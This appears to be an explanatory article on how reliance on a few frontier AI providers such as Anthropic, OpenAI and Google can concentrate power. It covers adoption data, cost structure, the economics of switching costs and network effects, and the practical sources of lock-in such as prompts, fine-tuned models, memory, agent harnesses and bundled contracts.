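# Dependence on a few AI providers as a source of concentrated power

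## Who supplies frontier AI and who relies on it

Most organisations that use advanced artificial intelligence pay for access to models they do not own. These models are large programs trained on text, images and code. The few companies that develop them and run them in data centres are called *providers*. A *frontier AI service* gives customers access to one of the most capable current models, either through an interface for other programs (an API) or through a product such as a chatbot or a coding agent. Businesses and public bodies have begun to arrange work around these services. As with railways and telephone networks, this raises the question of whether a supplier can make demands of customers who cannot easily do without it. The answer depends partly on who the providers are, what they need from their own suppliers, and how heavily customers use their services.

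### From chip to answer

The supply of frontier AI has four layers. The lowest consists of chips, including graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD and the processors that Google (TPU) and Amazon (Trainium) design themselves. The second consists of cloud data centres, which Amazon, Microsoft, Google and a few others own and rent out. The third consists of models, which AI providers train and run in these data centres. The top layer consists of products and agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with many steps). Providers sell some of these themselves, and other firms build many more using rented models.

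An insurer might buy claims software from a small firm that relies on Anthropic's model, Claude. When an employee asks for a summary of a storm claim, the software adds its own instructions and the claim file and sends everything to Anthropic through the API. Anthropic splits the text into tokens, the word fragments by which it bills, and routes the job to chips in a data center. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Anthropic spent years on a routing layer that spreads work over Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips in several clouds. The chips compute the answer token by token, and it returns by the same route. Anthropic charges the software firm for the tokens, and the software firm charges the insurer a subscription. The insurer may have no contract with Anthropic, the cloud provider or the chip maker, yet an outage or refusal at any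 of these layers would affect its claims desk.

### The providers at the end of 2026

Four American companies stand out. The table shows their suppliers and backers, and the share of businesses that pay them. Kharazian (2026) measured that share in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* from the October payments of US firms that use Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending.

| Provider | Main product | Share of Ramp's business customers paying | Computing power | Corporate backers |
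|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | 44.8% | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | 40.6% | Chiefly Microsoft | Microsoft, Nvidia |
| SpaceXAI | Grok | 6.3% | SpaceX | Subsidiary of SpaceX |
| Google | Gemini | No comparable figure | Its own | Subsidiary of Alphabet |

Only 56.8% of Ramp's customers pay for any AI, so some must pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. The overlap is at least 44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8, or 28.6% of customers, which is at least half of the firms that pay for AI. This suggests that firms have a choice of provider, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because a firm's two subscriptions may belong to different departments that can each use only one. Payment data also understate the use of Google's AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that the Ramp series leave out free tools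 such as Gemini and AI features inside other software.

The order is different among consumers. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Monthly counts include people who don't use an app every week, so ChatGPT's lead is probably larger than these figures suggest. Meta and a group of mainly Chinese developers of *open-weight models* rank behind the four. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them without the developer's continuing permission, but these models trail the best closed ones by some months.

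The cloud companies that the table lists as suppliers and backers are also customers and competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and sell competing ones. In the prospectus that Forlini describes, Anthropic warns investors that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first and could learn about its business from its orders. SpaceX, which owns a rival provider, has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of computing power through 2029. OpenAI relies more heavily on a single partner. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* calculates that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power and a shareholder.

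Shares in a provider do not always bring votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting stock held mainly by strategic business partners, while a company of the founders is to hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon has also capped its stake at 12% and that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Any influence the cloud companies have over Anthropic therefore comes more from computing capacity and money than from shareholder votes. Competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union have been looking into such partnerships since 2023 and 2024.

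Anthropic is trying to rely less on its competitors. Forlini describes a plan to lease capacity in data centres that outside partners will set up for it, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. This would replace some of that reliance with a large fixed debt to landlords and chip suppliers.

### Who relies on them, and how much

Estimates of business adoption range widely, mostly because they count different things. The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of firms whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. For late September and early October 2026, the share was 24.6% of all US businesses (reproduced in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Among firms with 250 or more employees, it averaged 40.7% over six rounds of the survey (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero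 and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) warns against averaging such figures or reading them as a trend, because each has its own population, period and definition of use. The Census figure is the best guide to AI's reach across the American economy, whereas Ramp's 56.8% comes from a sample of its own customers.

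Firms can also use AI without relying on it much. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed spent an average of 1.5 hours a week with AI, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. That survey came out in early 2026, before much of the year's growth, but Ramp's later data show that the typical buyer still spent little. In October the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI. The top 1% spent a median of $10,200 per employee per month, and Kharazian finds that this 1% accounts for 80% of what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of these firms are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and customer support for another 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June.

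Deep reliance on AI is so far concentrated in a small group of firms and in one kind of work, software engineering. People also still direct most AI use. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that business use of AI drops sharply at weekends, as other corporate spending does, which would be odd if agents were working around the clock on their own. But staff could still be handing over large pieces of work during the week that they would struggle to take back.

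Heavy customers matter to the providers too. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, about 80% of it from enterprises that pay by use. Many of these contracts let the customer cut its usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic's own obligations are far less flexible. They total up to $750 billion including chip leases, according to Kahn, or roughly $800 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic therefore has reason to fear losing its largest customers, and it has begun to offer discounts to those that sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend.

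### Why there are so few

The standard account of the industry's cost structure is Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*. They distinguish three costs. Pre-training, the creation of a general model, is a very large expense that a developer pays once per model. Fine-tuning adapts the model to a particular use and costs much less. Running the model for a customer, known as inference, costs little per request. If *F* is the fixed cost, *c* the cost of serving one unit and *q* the number of units sold, the average cost is

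*F*/*q* + *c*.

Suppose each provider has fixed costs of $10 billion and spends another $1 to supply each unit it sells. A provider that sells 1 billion units must earn $11 on each to break even, while one that sells 10 billion needs only $2. Because of these economies of scale, the smaller provider cannot match that price without losing money. Korinek and Vipra also point to economies of scope. The same model can correct prose, find errors in code and answer health questions, so a provider can spread its fixed costs over many industries.

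Anthropic fits the pattern: by two different counts, most of its computing money goes into models that customers have yet to use. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports a computing bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, with less than a third of it for serving customers. Kahn gives $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research and development computing and infrastructure, a total that evidently includes a wider range of costs.

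Scarce inputs make it even harder for new companies to enter the market. Over the fifteen years before Korinek and Vipra wrote, the computing power used for frontier models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and spending on it grew about threefold a year. New chip factories are slow and expensive to build. Skilled researchers prefer employers with enough computing power for frontier work, so a company that lacks chips also finds it harder to hire. Large technology companies also have the advantage of data from their own platforms.

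Several companies still compete at the frontier. By November 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, sixteen developers had overtaken the original GPT-4, the OpenAI model that had led the field a year earlier. The company xAI, now part of SpaceX, reached the top three within seventeen months of its founding. The leading models were also close in quality. On a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers, the top model led the second by 37 points, which gave it only a 55.3% chance of winning a comparison between them. Any company that could spend enough was able to enter the market. The high cost keeps the number of providers small, but which companies they are can change.

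Several of the market facts in the paper have since changed:

- At the end of 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft, whose AI products ran on OpenAI's models, together took 69% of spending on generative AI, and Google 7%. Anthropic was too small for an entry of its own. It now has more paying firms than OpenAI in Ramp's data, a different measure but a clear reversal.
- OpenAI's valuation of $157 billion in October 2024 towered over its competitors'. By June 2026 Anthropic's stood at $965 billion, as Fortune (2026) reports.
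- In 2024 OpenAI insisted that its investors, Nvidia among them, stay out of rival companies. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia committed up to $5 billion and $10 billion to Anthropic, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.
- Prices in 2024 barely covered the cost of running the models. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was almost seven times what it spent on serving tokens.

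The last change is the most relevant to power and the easiest to misread. A wide margin over serving costs may reflect a hold over customers, but a provider with high fixed costs needs such a margin just to pay for its research. The average price per million tokens in Ramp's data fell by 21% in one month in autumn 2026, which is hard to reconcile with providers being able to charge what they like. Neither the cost structure nor the scarcity of computing power has changed since 2024.

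### Dependence, leverage and concentrated power

How much a customer needs its provider is a question about alternatives. Let *V* be what the present service is worth to the customer after paying for it, *W* what the best alternative would be worth, and *S* the *switching cost*, meaning everything the customer must spend or lose to move, beyond the new provider's price. The customer's *outside option* is *W* − *S*, the best it can do without its present provider. *Dependence* is the gap between the two:

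*V* − (*W* − *S*) = (*V* − *W*) + *S*.

With *V* at 100, *W* at 95 and *S* at 20, the outside option is 75 and dependence is 25. Five of those points come from the better service (*V* − *W*) and 20 from the difficulty of switching (*S*). Rules that make switching easier reduce only the part that comes from *S*.

*Leverage* is the ability to get a concession from someone by threatening to worsen or end a relationship they depend on. The concession may be a higher price, data, exclusivity or obedience to a rule. *Power concentration* means that a few people or organisations make decisions that others can no longer check or contest. A provider with leverage over one insurer does not yet have that kind of power, because courts, regulators and competitors can still constrain it. Korinek and Vipra expect market concentration to turn into such power if AI comes to perform any cognitive task that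 humans can, because the market for AI would then be the whole economy.

Market concentration, customer lock-in and a provider's power to extract concessions can each exist without the other two, though discussions of the subject often treat them as one thing. A customer is *locked in* when switching would cost it more than it would gain by leaving. Suppose the insurer can choose between only two providers, with equally good models that its software can exchange overnight. The market is highly concentrated, but the insurer is free to leave, and neither provider can extract concessions as long as the two compete. Suppose instead that there are twenty providers of equal size, and the insurer has spent a year fitting its forms and tests to one of them. Moving would cost $2 million and save $500,000, so the insurer is locked in. But if it holds a long contract with a fixed price and guaranteed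 service, its provider can extract nothing until the contract ends. Now suppose there are still twenty equal providers and switching is free, but a hurricane brings a surge of claims and only the insurer's current provider has spare capacity that week. By threatening to sell that capacity to someone else, the provider can triple its price or demand the right to train on the claim files, even though it has only a twentieth of the market and the insurer is not locked in.

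## The economics of switching costs

Since the 1980s, economists have studied how the cost of changing suppliers affects prices, mostly in markets such as banking, telephones and computer software. Lock-in gives a supplier power over its existing customers, but it also makes suppliers compete harder for new ones. The price customers end up paying depends on which effect is stronger.

### How much more a locked-in customer will pay

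Suppose two providers sell identical models, and each spends *c* a month to serve a customer, including that customer's share of research costs. If one provider charges more than *c*, the other can charge slightly less, win the customer and still make a profit. The two undercut each other until the price reaches *c*, where neither gains from another cut. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and it can happen with only two sellers.

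Now add a switching cost *s*. A customer that expects to need the service for *T* more months compares *T* payments at its provider's price *p* with *T* payments at the rival's price *p*ᵣ plus the cost of moving. It stays as long as *pT* ≤ *p*ᵣ*T* + *s*, or

*p* ≤ *p*ᵣ + *s*/*T*.

If a rival charges $100,000 a month, moving costs $600,000 and the customer expects to need the service for another 12 months, the switching cost comes to $50,000 a month. The customer will therefore pay its current provider up to $150,000 a month before it leaves. The limit is lower for customers that plan further ahead, because they have longer to recover the cost of moving. It is about $117,000 a month for a customer with a three-year horizon and $300,000 for one with a three-month horizon.

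Providers also differ in quality. If the present service is worth *d* more per month to the customer than the rival's, the limit becomes

*p* ≤ *p*ᵣ + *d* + *s*/*T*.

If the provider is better by $20,000 a month, it can charge up to $170,000. If the rival is better by $20,000, the limit falls to $130,000, and if the rival is better by $50,000, the provider can charge no more than the rival does, despite the switching cost. A new model release can change *d* overnight, while *s* usually changes more slowly. At the limit price, the customer's dependence, meaning the gap between what it has and its outside option, is zero because the provider has captured the whole gap through the price.

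These limits hold only if the rival's price doesn't change. A rival that expects to keep the customer for years might pay the switching cost. *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2006) shows that when products are identical and the relationship has no end date, a provider can add at most (1 − δ)*s* a month to its price, where *s* is the switching cost and δ is today's value of a dollar received next month. With δ at 0.99, a switching cost of $600,000 supports a premium of only $6,000 a month. If the provider charged more, a rival could cover the $600,000 and earn it back from the customer later. The $50,000 premium therefore applies to a customer whose business is worth little to any provider after the twelve months.

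### Low prices first, higher prices later

Providers can foresee the profit from a locked-in customer before they sign one. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), the standard survey of the subject, starts from a model with two identical sellers, one buyer and two periods, in which contracts cover only the current period. The model is easiest to solve by working backward from the second period.

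In the second period the rival cannot go below *c* without losing money, so the seller that already has the customer can charge *c* + *s*. That gives it a profit of *s*, worth δ*s* in the first period, when neither seller has the customer yet. Both are willing to give up that much to win it, and they bid the first price down to *c* − δ*s*. The customer's two payments, valued at the start, add up to

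(*c* − δ*s*) + δ(*c* + *s*) = *c* + δ*c*,

which is exactly what it costs to serve the customer.

Suppose each period lasts a year, *c* is $1.2 million, *s* is $600,000 and δ is 0.9. In the first year the customer pays $660,000, or $55,000 a month, which is well below cost. In the second it pays $1.8 million, or $150,000 a month. The discounted total is $2.28 million, the same as without a switching cost. The customer pays 50% more than the service costs in the second year, when it is locked in, but the first-year discount offsets the overcharge.

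A high price for existing customers does not by itself show that lock-in has harmed them, and Farrell and Klemperer do not consider a low introductory price predatory. Margins on AI services rose from thin in 2024 to wide in 2026. This is consistent with the switching-cost model, but cheaper computing and the need to cover large research costs could explain it equally well.

In this simplest version, the buyer does not need foresight, because competition between farsighted sellers produces the discount anyway. The buyer does need it when the sellers differ. Suppose serving the customer in the second year costs provider A $1 million and provider B $1.2 million. A's customer will later pay up to $1.8 million, because the alternative provider has higher costs, while B's customer will pay at most $1.6 million. A buyer that compares only first-year prices will miss this difference.

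Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, uses the term "bargain-then-ripoff" for low early prices followed by high later ones. He treats whether the early bargain makes up for the later prices as the central question in the field, and concludes that it usually does not. Even a bargain that fully compensates customers distorts what they buy. When a printer sells below cost and its ink is expensive, for example, customers choose too large a printer and then print too little. Low token prices in the first year could likewise lead a firm to build AI into tasks that are not worth the second-year price.

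### Why the early discount may not be enough

Some buyers never demand the discount because they expect to switch providers soon. *Procrastination Markets* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2021) models customers who multiply all future costs and savings by a factor β below 1 and wrongly expect to be more patient next time. If β is 0.7, the customer in the earlier example weighs an immediate switching cost of $600,000 against only 70% of the later savings, so the highest price it tolerates rises from $150,000 to about $171,000 a month.

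Procrastination can push the limit much higher. A customer that means to switch can always wait for the next offer and pay the premium in the meantime. In the example, it will keep waiting as long as the total premium until the next offer stays below (1 − β)*s*/β, about $257,000. If a new offer arrives every six months, that is $43,000 a month, less than the $71,000 it would tolerate anyway. If offers arrive monthly, the customer will tolerate a premium of up to $257,000 a month, always intending to leave next month. More competitors and more marketing can therefore raise prices by making offers more frequent, which Heidhues and colleagues call a competition paradox.

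The same optimism weakens competition for new customers. A buyer who expects to find something better soon has little reason to compare first offers, so sellers have little reason to improve them. Sign-up bonuses do not solve the problem, because a customer who plans to collect each one in turn takes one and then stays. The theory is about households and services such as electricity and credit cards, where customers often fail to switch to better deals. A company with a purchasing department should do better, though a manager who gets credit for this year's savings and leaves next year's migration to a successor has much the same incentives as those households.

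Sellers may also offer new customers less than they could. Farrell and Klemperer point out that very low introductory prices attract people who leave when the offer ends, and that firms may instead spend the expected profit on advertising, which does nothing for the buyer. According to Klemperer, an established firm also has less reason to bid as much as it can for a new customer, because it can expect some future profit without winning that customer now, by later winning over the rivals' customers who find it easiest to switch.

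Farrell and Shapiro (1988), in *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs*, studied two sellers that face old and new buyers at the same time. The seller with attached customers usually concentrates on them and leaves new buyers to its rival. Switching costs can therefore make it easier to enter a market, and can encourage entry even when it is inefficient. A newcomer can survive by selling to customers who have not yet chosen a supplier, at least while there are enough of them. Entry becomes hard when a newcomer needs other firms' existing customers to reach a workable size. This could matter a good deal in AI once the number of new customers stops growing, because fixed costs are so high.

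Contracts that leave later terms open also weaken the customer's position. Suppose a rival charges $100,000 a month and switching costs $600,000. A customer with twelve months to go accepts $150,000 a month from its current provider, which may revise the price halfway through. With six months left, the provider can charge up to $100,000 + $600,000/6, or $200,000 a month, before switching would save the customer money. If it charges that much, the customer will have paid $900,000 more over the year than the rival would have charged, although switching on the first day would have cost $600,000. A customer that foresaw the increase would have refused to pay more than $100,000 a month in the first half.

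A fixed price would prevent this, but not a decline in quality. Farrell and Klemperer note that sellers can exploit locked-in customers with poor quality as easily as with high prices, and that quality is often hard to write into a contract. A provider that has promised not to raise its price could still slow its responses or tighten its usage limits. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, argue that customers who cannot easily leave an AI supplier also have less reason to monitor it for harm. A provider can also threaten customers with things other than a price increase.

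Finally, the two-period model treats *s* as a fixed number, but a customer's switching cost may rise as it uses a service more. Suppose the sellers expect a switching cost of $600,000 and set the first-year price at $660,000, but heavy use raises the switching cost to $1 million by the second year. The provider can then charge $2.2 million, and the discounted total is $2.64 million, $360,000 more than the cost of serving the customer. If the sellers had foreseen the increase, they would have bid the first-year price down to $300,000 and the customer would have lost nothing.

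*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes this in a model of the AI industry. A firm that builds an application on one provider's model learns that model's strengths and failures, which makes further work with it cheaper, and at least some of this knowledge is no use with a competing model. If the effect is weak, the provider does best to charge a high fee and let the customer leave when a rival appears. If it is strong, the provider does best to charge a low fee at first, because cheap access leads to more use, which makes the customer easier to keep. The discount therefore also helps to create the lock-in, whereas in the two-period model it only compensates the customer for it. The result is theoretical, and it weakens if the customer can transfer its experience to a competing model, since Xu and colleagues find that providers then have more trouble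 keeping the customer.

Sellers can also raise switching costs deliberately. Klemperer's examples include Gillette, which repeatedly redesigned its razors so that other manufacturers' blades would not fit, and Kodak, which tried to stop independent firms from repairing its photocopiers.

### Do switching costs raise prices overall?

A seller that must charge everyone the same price has to choose between a low price that attracts new customers and a high one that earns more from existing customers. Beggs and Klemperer (1992), in *Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs*, modelled two such sellers in a market that never ends, where new customers arrive and some old ones leave in every period. In their model, prices and profits were both higher than without switching costs.

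Part of the reason is that a seller with many locked-in customers has more to lose from a price cut, and so competes less aggressively. Economists call this the fat-cat effect. It gives a rival some reason to let the seller keep those customers, so the rival competes less aggressively too. Buyers' expectations also weaken price competition. A buyer who understands the market knows that a seller which wins many customers with a low price today will probably charge more later, so the discount is less attractive. Farrell and Klemperer find that switching costs can instead lower prices if buyers believe a price cut will last longer than their own current tastes. They consider this less likely and presume that switching costs usually raise both prices and profits. In 2006, however, they knew of no convincing field evidence on profits and could cite only a laboratory experiment.

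Dubé and colleagues challenged that presumption. Beggs and Klemperer had assumed that customers never switch once attached to a seller. Dubé and colleagues let products differ and customers sometimes leave, so a seller has to keep its customers as well as exploit them. As the switching cost rises from zero in their model, average prices first fall and then rise. In one example, prices were still lower than with no switching cost when a customer had a 77% chance of staying with the same product. When they made sellers ignore the future, so that none cut prices to win later business, prices rose as soon as the switching cost rose above zero.

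To see which part of the curve real markets are on, they used the purchase records of several hundred households in a Midwestern city between 1993 and 1995. If a household switches to a different orange juice during a sale and keeps buying it after the sale ends, this suggests that changing brands has some cost. They estimated this cost at 15 to 60% of the purchase price for juice and margarine, then simulated competition between the sellers with and without it. In the version published in 2009, the simulated prices were up to 18% lower with switching costs, and they did not rise even when the switching cost was about as large as the price of the product.

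Cabral (2009), in *Commentaries and Rejoinder*, explains why small switching costs can lower prices. When the switching cost is small, the customer's current seller raises its price by about as much as its rival lowers its own. If both are about equally likely to make the sale, these changes cancel out on average. Both sellers also have a reason to cut prices, because having the customer next time is valuable. The argument requires low switching costs and similar sellers. If the current seller also has the better product, it makes most of the sales at its raised price, and the changes no longer cancel out. When switching costs are high, prices are higher than they would be with none.

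Evidence from telephone markets fits the upper part of this curve. Dubé and colleagues cite two studies in which prices fell after customers gained the right to keep their number when they switched companies. Contracts in that market tended to be long, so switching costs were probably high to begin with.

A juice shopper loses at most part of the price of a carton by changing brands. The customer in the earlier example would have to spend six months' fees to switch, so its position is closer to the one Beggs and Klemperer describe. A developer who could replace one AI model with another in an afternoon would be closer to the juice shopper, and the same provider may well serve both. The effect of switching costs also depends on market structure. *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs* (Fabra and García, 2012) finds that they slow the decline of a dominant firm and its prices but increase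 competition once firms are of similar size, and concludes that they are a concern only in concentrated markets. Frontier AI has few providers, but the two largest have similar shares of Ramp's business customers. On this theory, switching costs would do more harm if one of them became much larger than the other.

### Network effects

Customers may also stay with a provider because other people use it. A product has *network effects* if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. Telephones have direct network effects, because every new subscriber is someone else to call. Computers have indirect network effects, because more users attract more software. A switching cost, by contrast, comes from the customer's own past use, such as the files, training and systems it has built up.

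Suppose each additional firm on a service makes it worth $50 a month more to every other firm, and that the present provider has 900 other customers while its rival has 100. The difference is worth $40,000 a month. With equal quality otherwise, the customer from the earlier example would now pay up to

$100,000 + $40,000 + $50,000 = $190,000.

If moving were free, the limit would still be $140,000. But if all the customers moved together, each would have 1,000 others on the rival's service instead of the 900 it has now, and the network would be worth $5,000 a month more to it. Each customer stays because it expects the others to stay, and it is hard to get them all to agree to move. Farrell and Klemperer describe this as a collective switching cost.

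In the two-period model, the same customer gets the early discount and pays more later. With network effects, a provider may attract early adopters with low prices and have later customers pay for the discount. Early choices then have too much influence, since later users inherit a network that suited someone else. Farrell and Klemperer expect markets with switching costs alone to be fairly stable, with large firms losing share to smaller ones. Strong network effects can instead tip a market towards a single supplier, and newcomers may then find it almost impossible to enter. Expectations alone can keep the leader in place. If everyone believes that a firm could win back any customers it lost, they may all choose it even if it never offers the best product or a low price.

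Direct network effects look weak for AI models. An insurer's summary of a storm claim does not improve just because other insurers use the same model. Indirect effects are more plausible, because a widely used provider attracts compatible tools and more workers know its products. But these effects did not stop Anthropic from overtaking OpenAI among Ramp's business customers.

Making it easier for one customer to move its data and settings reduces *s*, but the other users remain on the old service. The $40,000 gap in the example would disappear only if customers of one service could reach the customers and tools of the other. Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that AI agents could make such connections cheap, even where a platform resists them, by translating between data formats and operating websites as a person would.

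## What makes an AI service hard to leave

In the economic models above, the switching cost is a single number. For an AI service it is the sum of many smaller costs, some of which disappear when a contract ends while others grow with every month of use. In August 2026 two researchers at Princeton, Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, classified the "moats" that AI companies could build, meaning the barriers that keep competitors away from their customers. Narayanan and Kapur think that a customer who only buys answers from a model can leave cheaply, and for that reason they expect the price of those answers to fall towards the cost of computing them. Providers can escape this by selling products that customers cannot exchange so easily, such as coding agents or assistants that work across a whole company. The classification has five parts:

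- Embedding moats come from what builds up around a model in use, such as memory, documents and workflows.
- Ecosystem moats come from other users and developers. Narayanan and Kapur consider them weak so far: OpenAI's store for custom chatbots was unsuccessful, and Claude's plugins are too thin to hold customers.
- Commercial moats come from contracts and bundles.
- Behavioural moats come from people's skills, habits and attachments.
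- Pricing strategies, such as a fee for each support ticket the AI resolves, let a provider profit from lock-in it already has. Narayanan and Kapur do not expect them soon, because providers cannot yet measure such results and both sides could cheat. A customer could put several problems into one ticket, and a provider could close tickets without solving anything.

### Prompts, tests and fine-tuned models

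The connection to a model is the easiest part to move. Almost every provider accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so a programmer can switch providers by changing an address, an access key and a model name. *What Inference Provider Lock-In Actually Looks Like in Production* (Kurup, 2026) compares the providers' documentation and finds that little else carries over. When a model calls a tool, for example, OpenAI sends the details as a string of text, whereas Anthropic sends a structured object and requires the tool's result to follow immediately. OpenAI also uses the same error code for sending requests too quickly, when the customer should wait and retry, and for using up a budget, when retrying doesn't help. Kurup works for DigitalOcean, which sells competing services, but anyone can check these differences in the providers' documentation.

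Prompts are the instructions and examples that a team adjusts until a model responds well. Models differ in how literally they follow instructions and how they fill gaps, so a prompt may work less well on another model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts tuned for each of eleven models on the other ten, using a test of logical inference. On average, the benefit of tuning did not transfer, but accuracy was only 1.4% lower than with the receiving model's ordinary prompt. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found that shortened prompts usually worked across six models, though in one setting a prompt from one model failed on the other five.

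Companies have had similar experiences. Tursio, which turns employees' questions into database searches, built its product on GPT-4 in 2023. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema et al., 2025) reports that Tursio's old prompts passed 98% of tests on GPT-4.1, and new ones passed all of them. Verint, whose question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month, considered changing provider as well as model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts et al., 2026) reports tests of a prompt written for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku on eleven other models. Two could not keep to the output format, but six answered more accurately than Haiku had. Verint chose an open-weight model from Alibaba as its main replacement, after adding some formatting examples to the prompt.

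Verint had to move off Claude 3 Haiku because the model was nearing retirement, and it faces such a migration about every twelve months. A customer whose model is being retired has to retest its prompts even if it stays with the same provider. Only the additional cost of choosing a competitor discourages it from leaving, and that may be much less than the full cost of migration.

Good tests make switching even easier. Kurup estimates that a team with automated tests of its real tasks can assess a new provider in about a day and switch within a week or two. Without such tests, the team discovers each hidden adjustment only when something fails. Tests and prompts are safest when customers store them independently of the provider. OpenAI, for example, said it would close its evaluation tool and its store of reusable prompts on 30 November 2026, and told customers to move their tests and prompts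 elsewhere.

Fine-tuned models are harder to move. The customer supplies examples of good answers, and the provider uses them to adjust a copy of its model. The customer keeps the examples, but OpenAI does not let customers download the adjusted model. OpenAI also shuts down fine-tuned models when it retires the model they are based on. From 6 January 2027, its existing customers can no longer create new ones, and on 14 January it will retire the main versions of GPT-4o. Microsoft offers longer support for fine-tuned GPT-4o, but only on its own platform, where hundreds of customers use such models, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). A customer that has kept its examples can instead use them to train an open-weight model and keep the resulting model.

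Cached context hardly accumulates at all. If many requests begin with the same long text, such as a policy manual, the provider can store the processed text and charge less for using it again. Anthropic charges 25% extra to store it and 90% less to reuse it, and by default keeps it for five minutes after each use. Ten requests in quick succession therefore cost

1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15

times the price of processing the manual once, instead of 10 times. The stored text is soon gone anyway, but the customer may have arranged its prompts around these rules. OpenAI and Google have different ones, so a customer that moved could lose part of the discount until it had rearranged them.

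### Memory and agents

A firm that uploads documents to an AI service normally keeps the originals, although it may have to rebuild the index that the service uses to search them. But the service itself writes its memory of a user. After hundreds of conversations, an assistant may have recorded that a claims manager wants short summaries and doubts one repair company's estimates, even though the manager never wrote this down. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that such a history makes leaving harder over the years, and that leaving is also psychologically hard when the history is intimate. Users can move some memory by exporting their chat history or having the old assistant write a summary, as Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* and Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* explain, but they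 cannot easily tell what a summary leaves out.

*Beyond Provenance* (2026) models memory as something that a user and a platform keep up to date together. In the model, making memory portable gives more services access to it now but leaves less of it in the long run. This result is theoretical, and users who want to leave may still prefer a smaller memory that they can take with them.

Agents also need a harness, the software that connects the model to files, tools and other programs. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven systems, most of them coding agents. Nine read instructions for recurring tasks from the same type of file, and OpenAI's Codex can import sessions and settings from Anthropic's Claude Code. Permissions are harder to move. Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI each use a different format for the rules on what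 an agent may do, so a firm that switches has to rewrite its rules and make sure the new agent cannot do more than the old one. It must also give the new agent access to each database and program, which may require another security review.

Coding agents create another kind of dependence, which *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) calls *software production lock-in*. It arises when a firm fits its development knowledge, agent workflows, tests and interfaces to one AI platform. Lock-in has long tied firms to particular programs or data centres, but this kind affects a firm's ability to change its programs, including the changes it would need to make to leave. A firm that loses its coding agent also loses the tool its engineers would have used to migrate.

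Schieferdecker's argument is conceptual. Coding agents can also make switching providers easier. When OpenAI replaces a model, it advises customers to ask Codex to adapt their software. A competitor's agent could do similar work for a firm that wants to leave OpenAI. Software production lock-in is therefore most serious for a firm that has no other capable agent, or whose engineers no longer understand the code well enough to check the agent's work.

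### Contracts and bundles

A committed-spend contract creates a switching cost that is easy to calculate. A firm that commits to spending $1.2 million in a year and leaves after spending $500,000 still owes $700,000. This cost shrinks as the firm uses the service and disappears when the contract ends, whereas memory and habits keep growing. Kurup's comparison shows that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access without such a commitment by default. Narayanan and Kapur doubt that contracts will hold customers for long, because experienced purchasing departments will demand portability before they sign and competition authorities can easily see the terms' effects.

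Bundling can discourage a customer from switching AI assistants even without a contract for AI. Microsoft includes Copilot in its office software, and Google does the same with Gemini. If a firm pays $40 per employee for an office suite that includes an assistant, and a competitor sells a separate assistant for $20, the firm saves nothing by giving up the bundled one. The competitor's assistant must therefore be worth at least $20 more per employee to the firm, even if both assistants cost the same to run. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable office suites, so bundling mostly helps Microsoft and Google.

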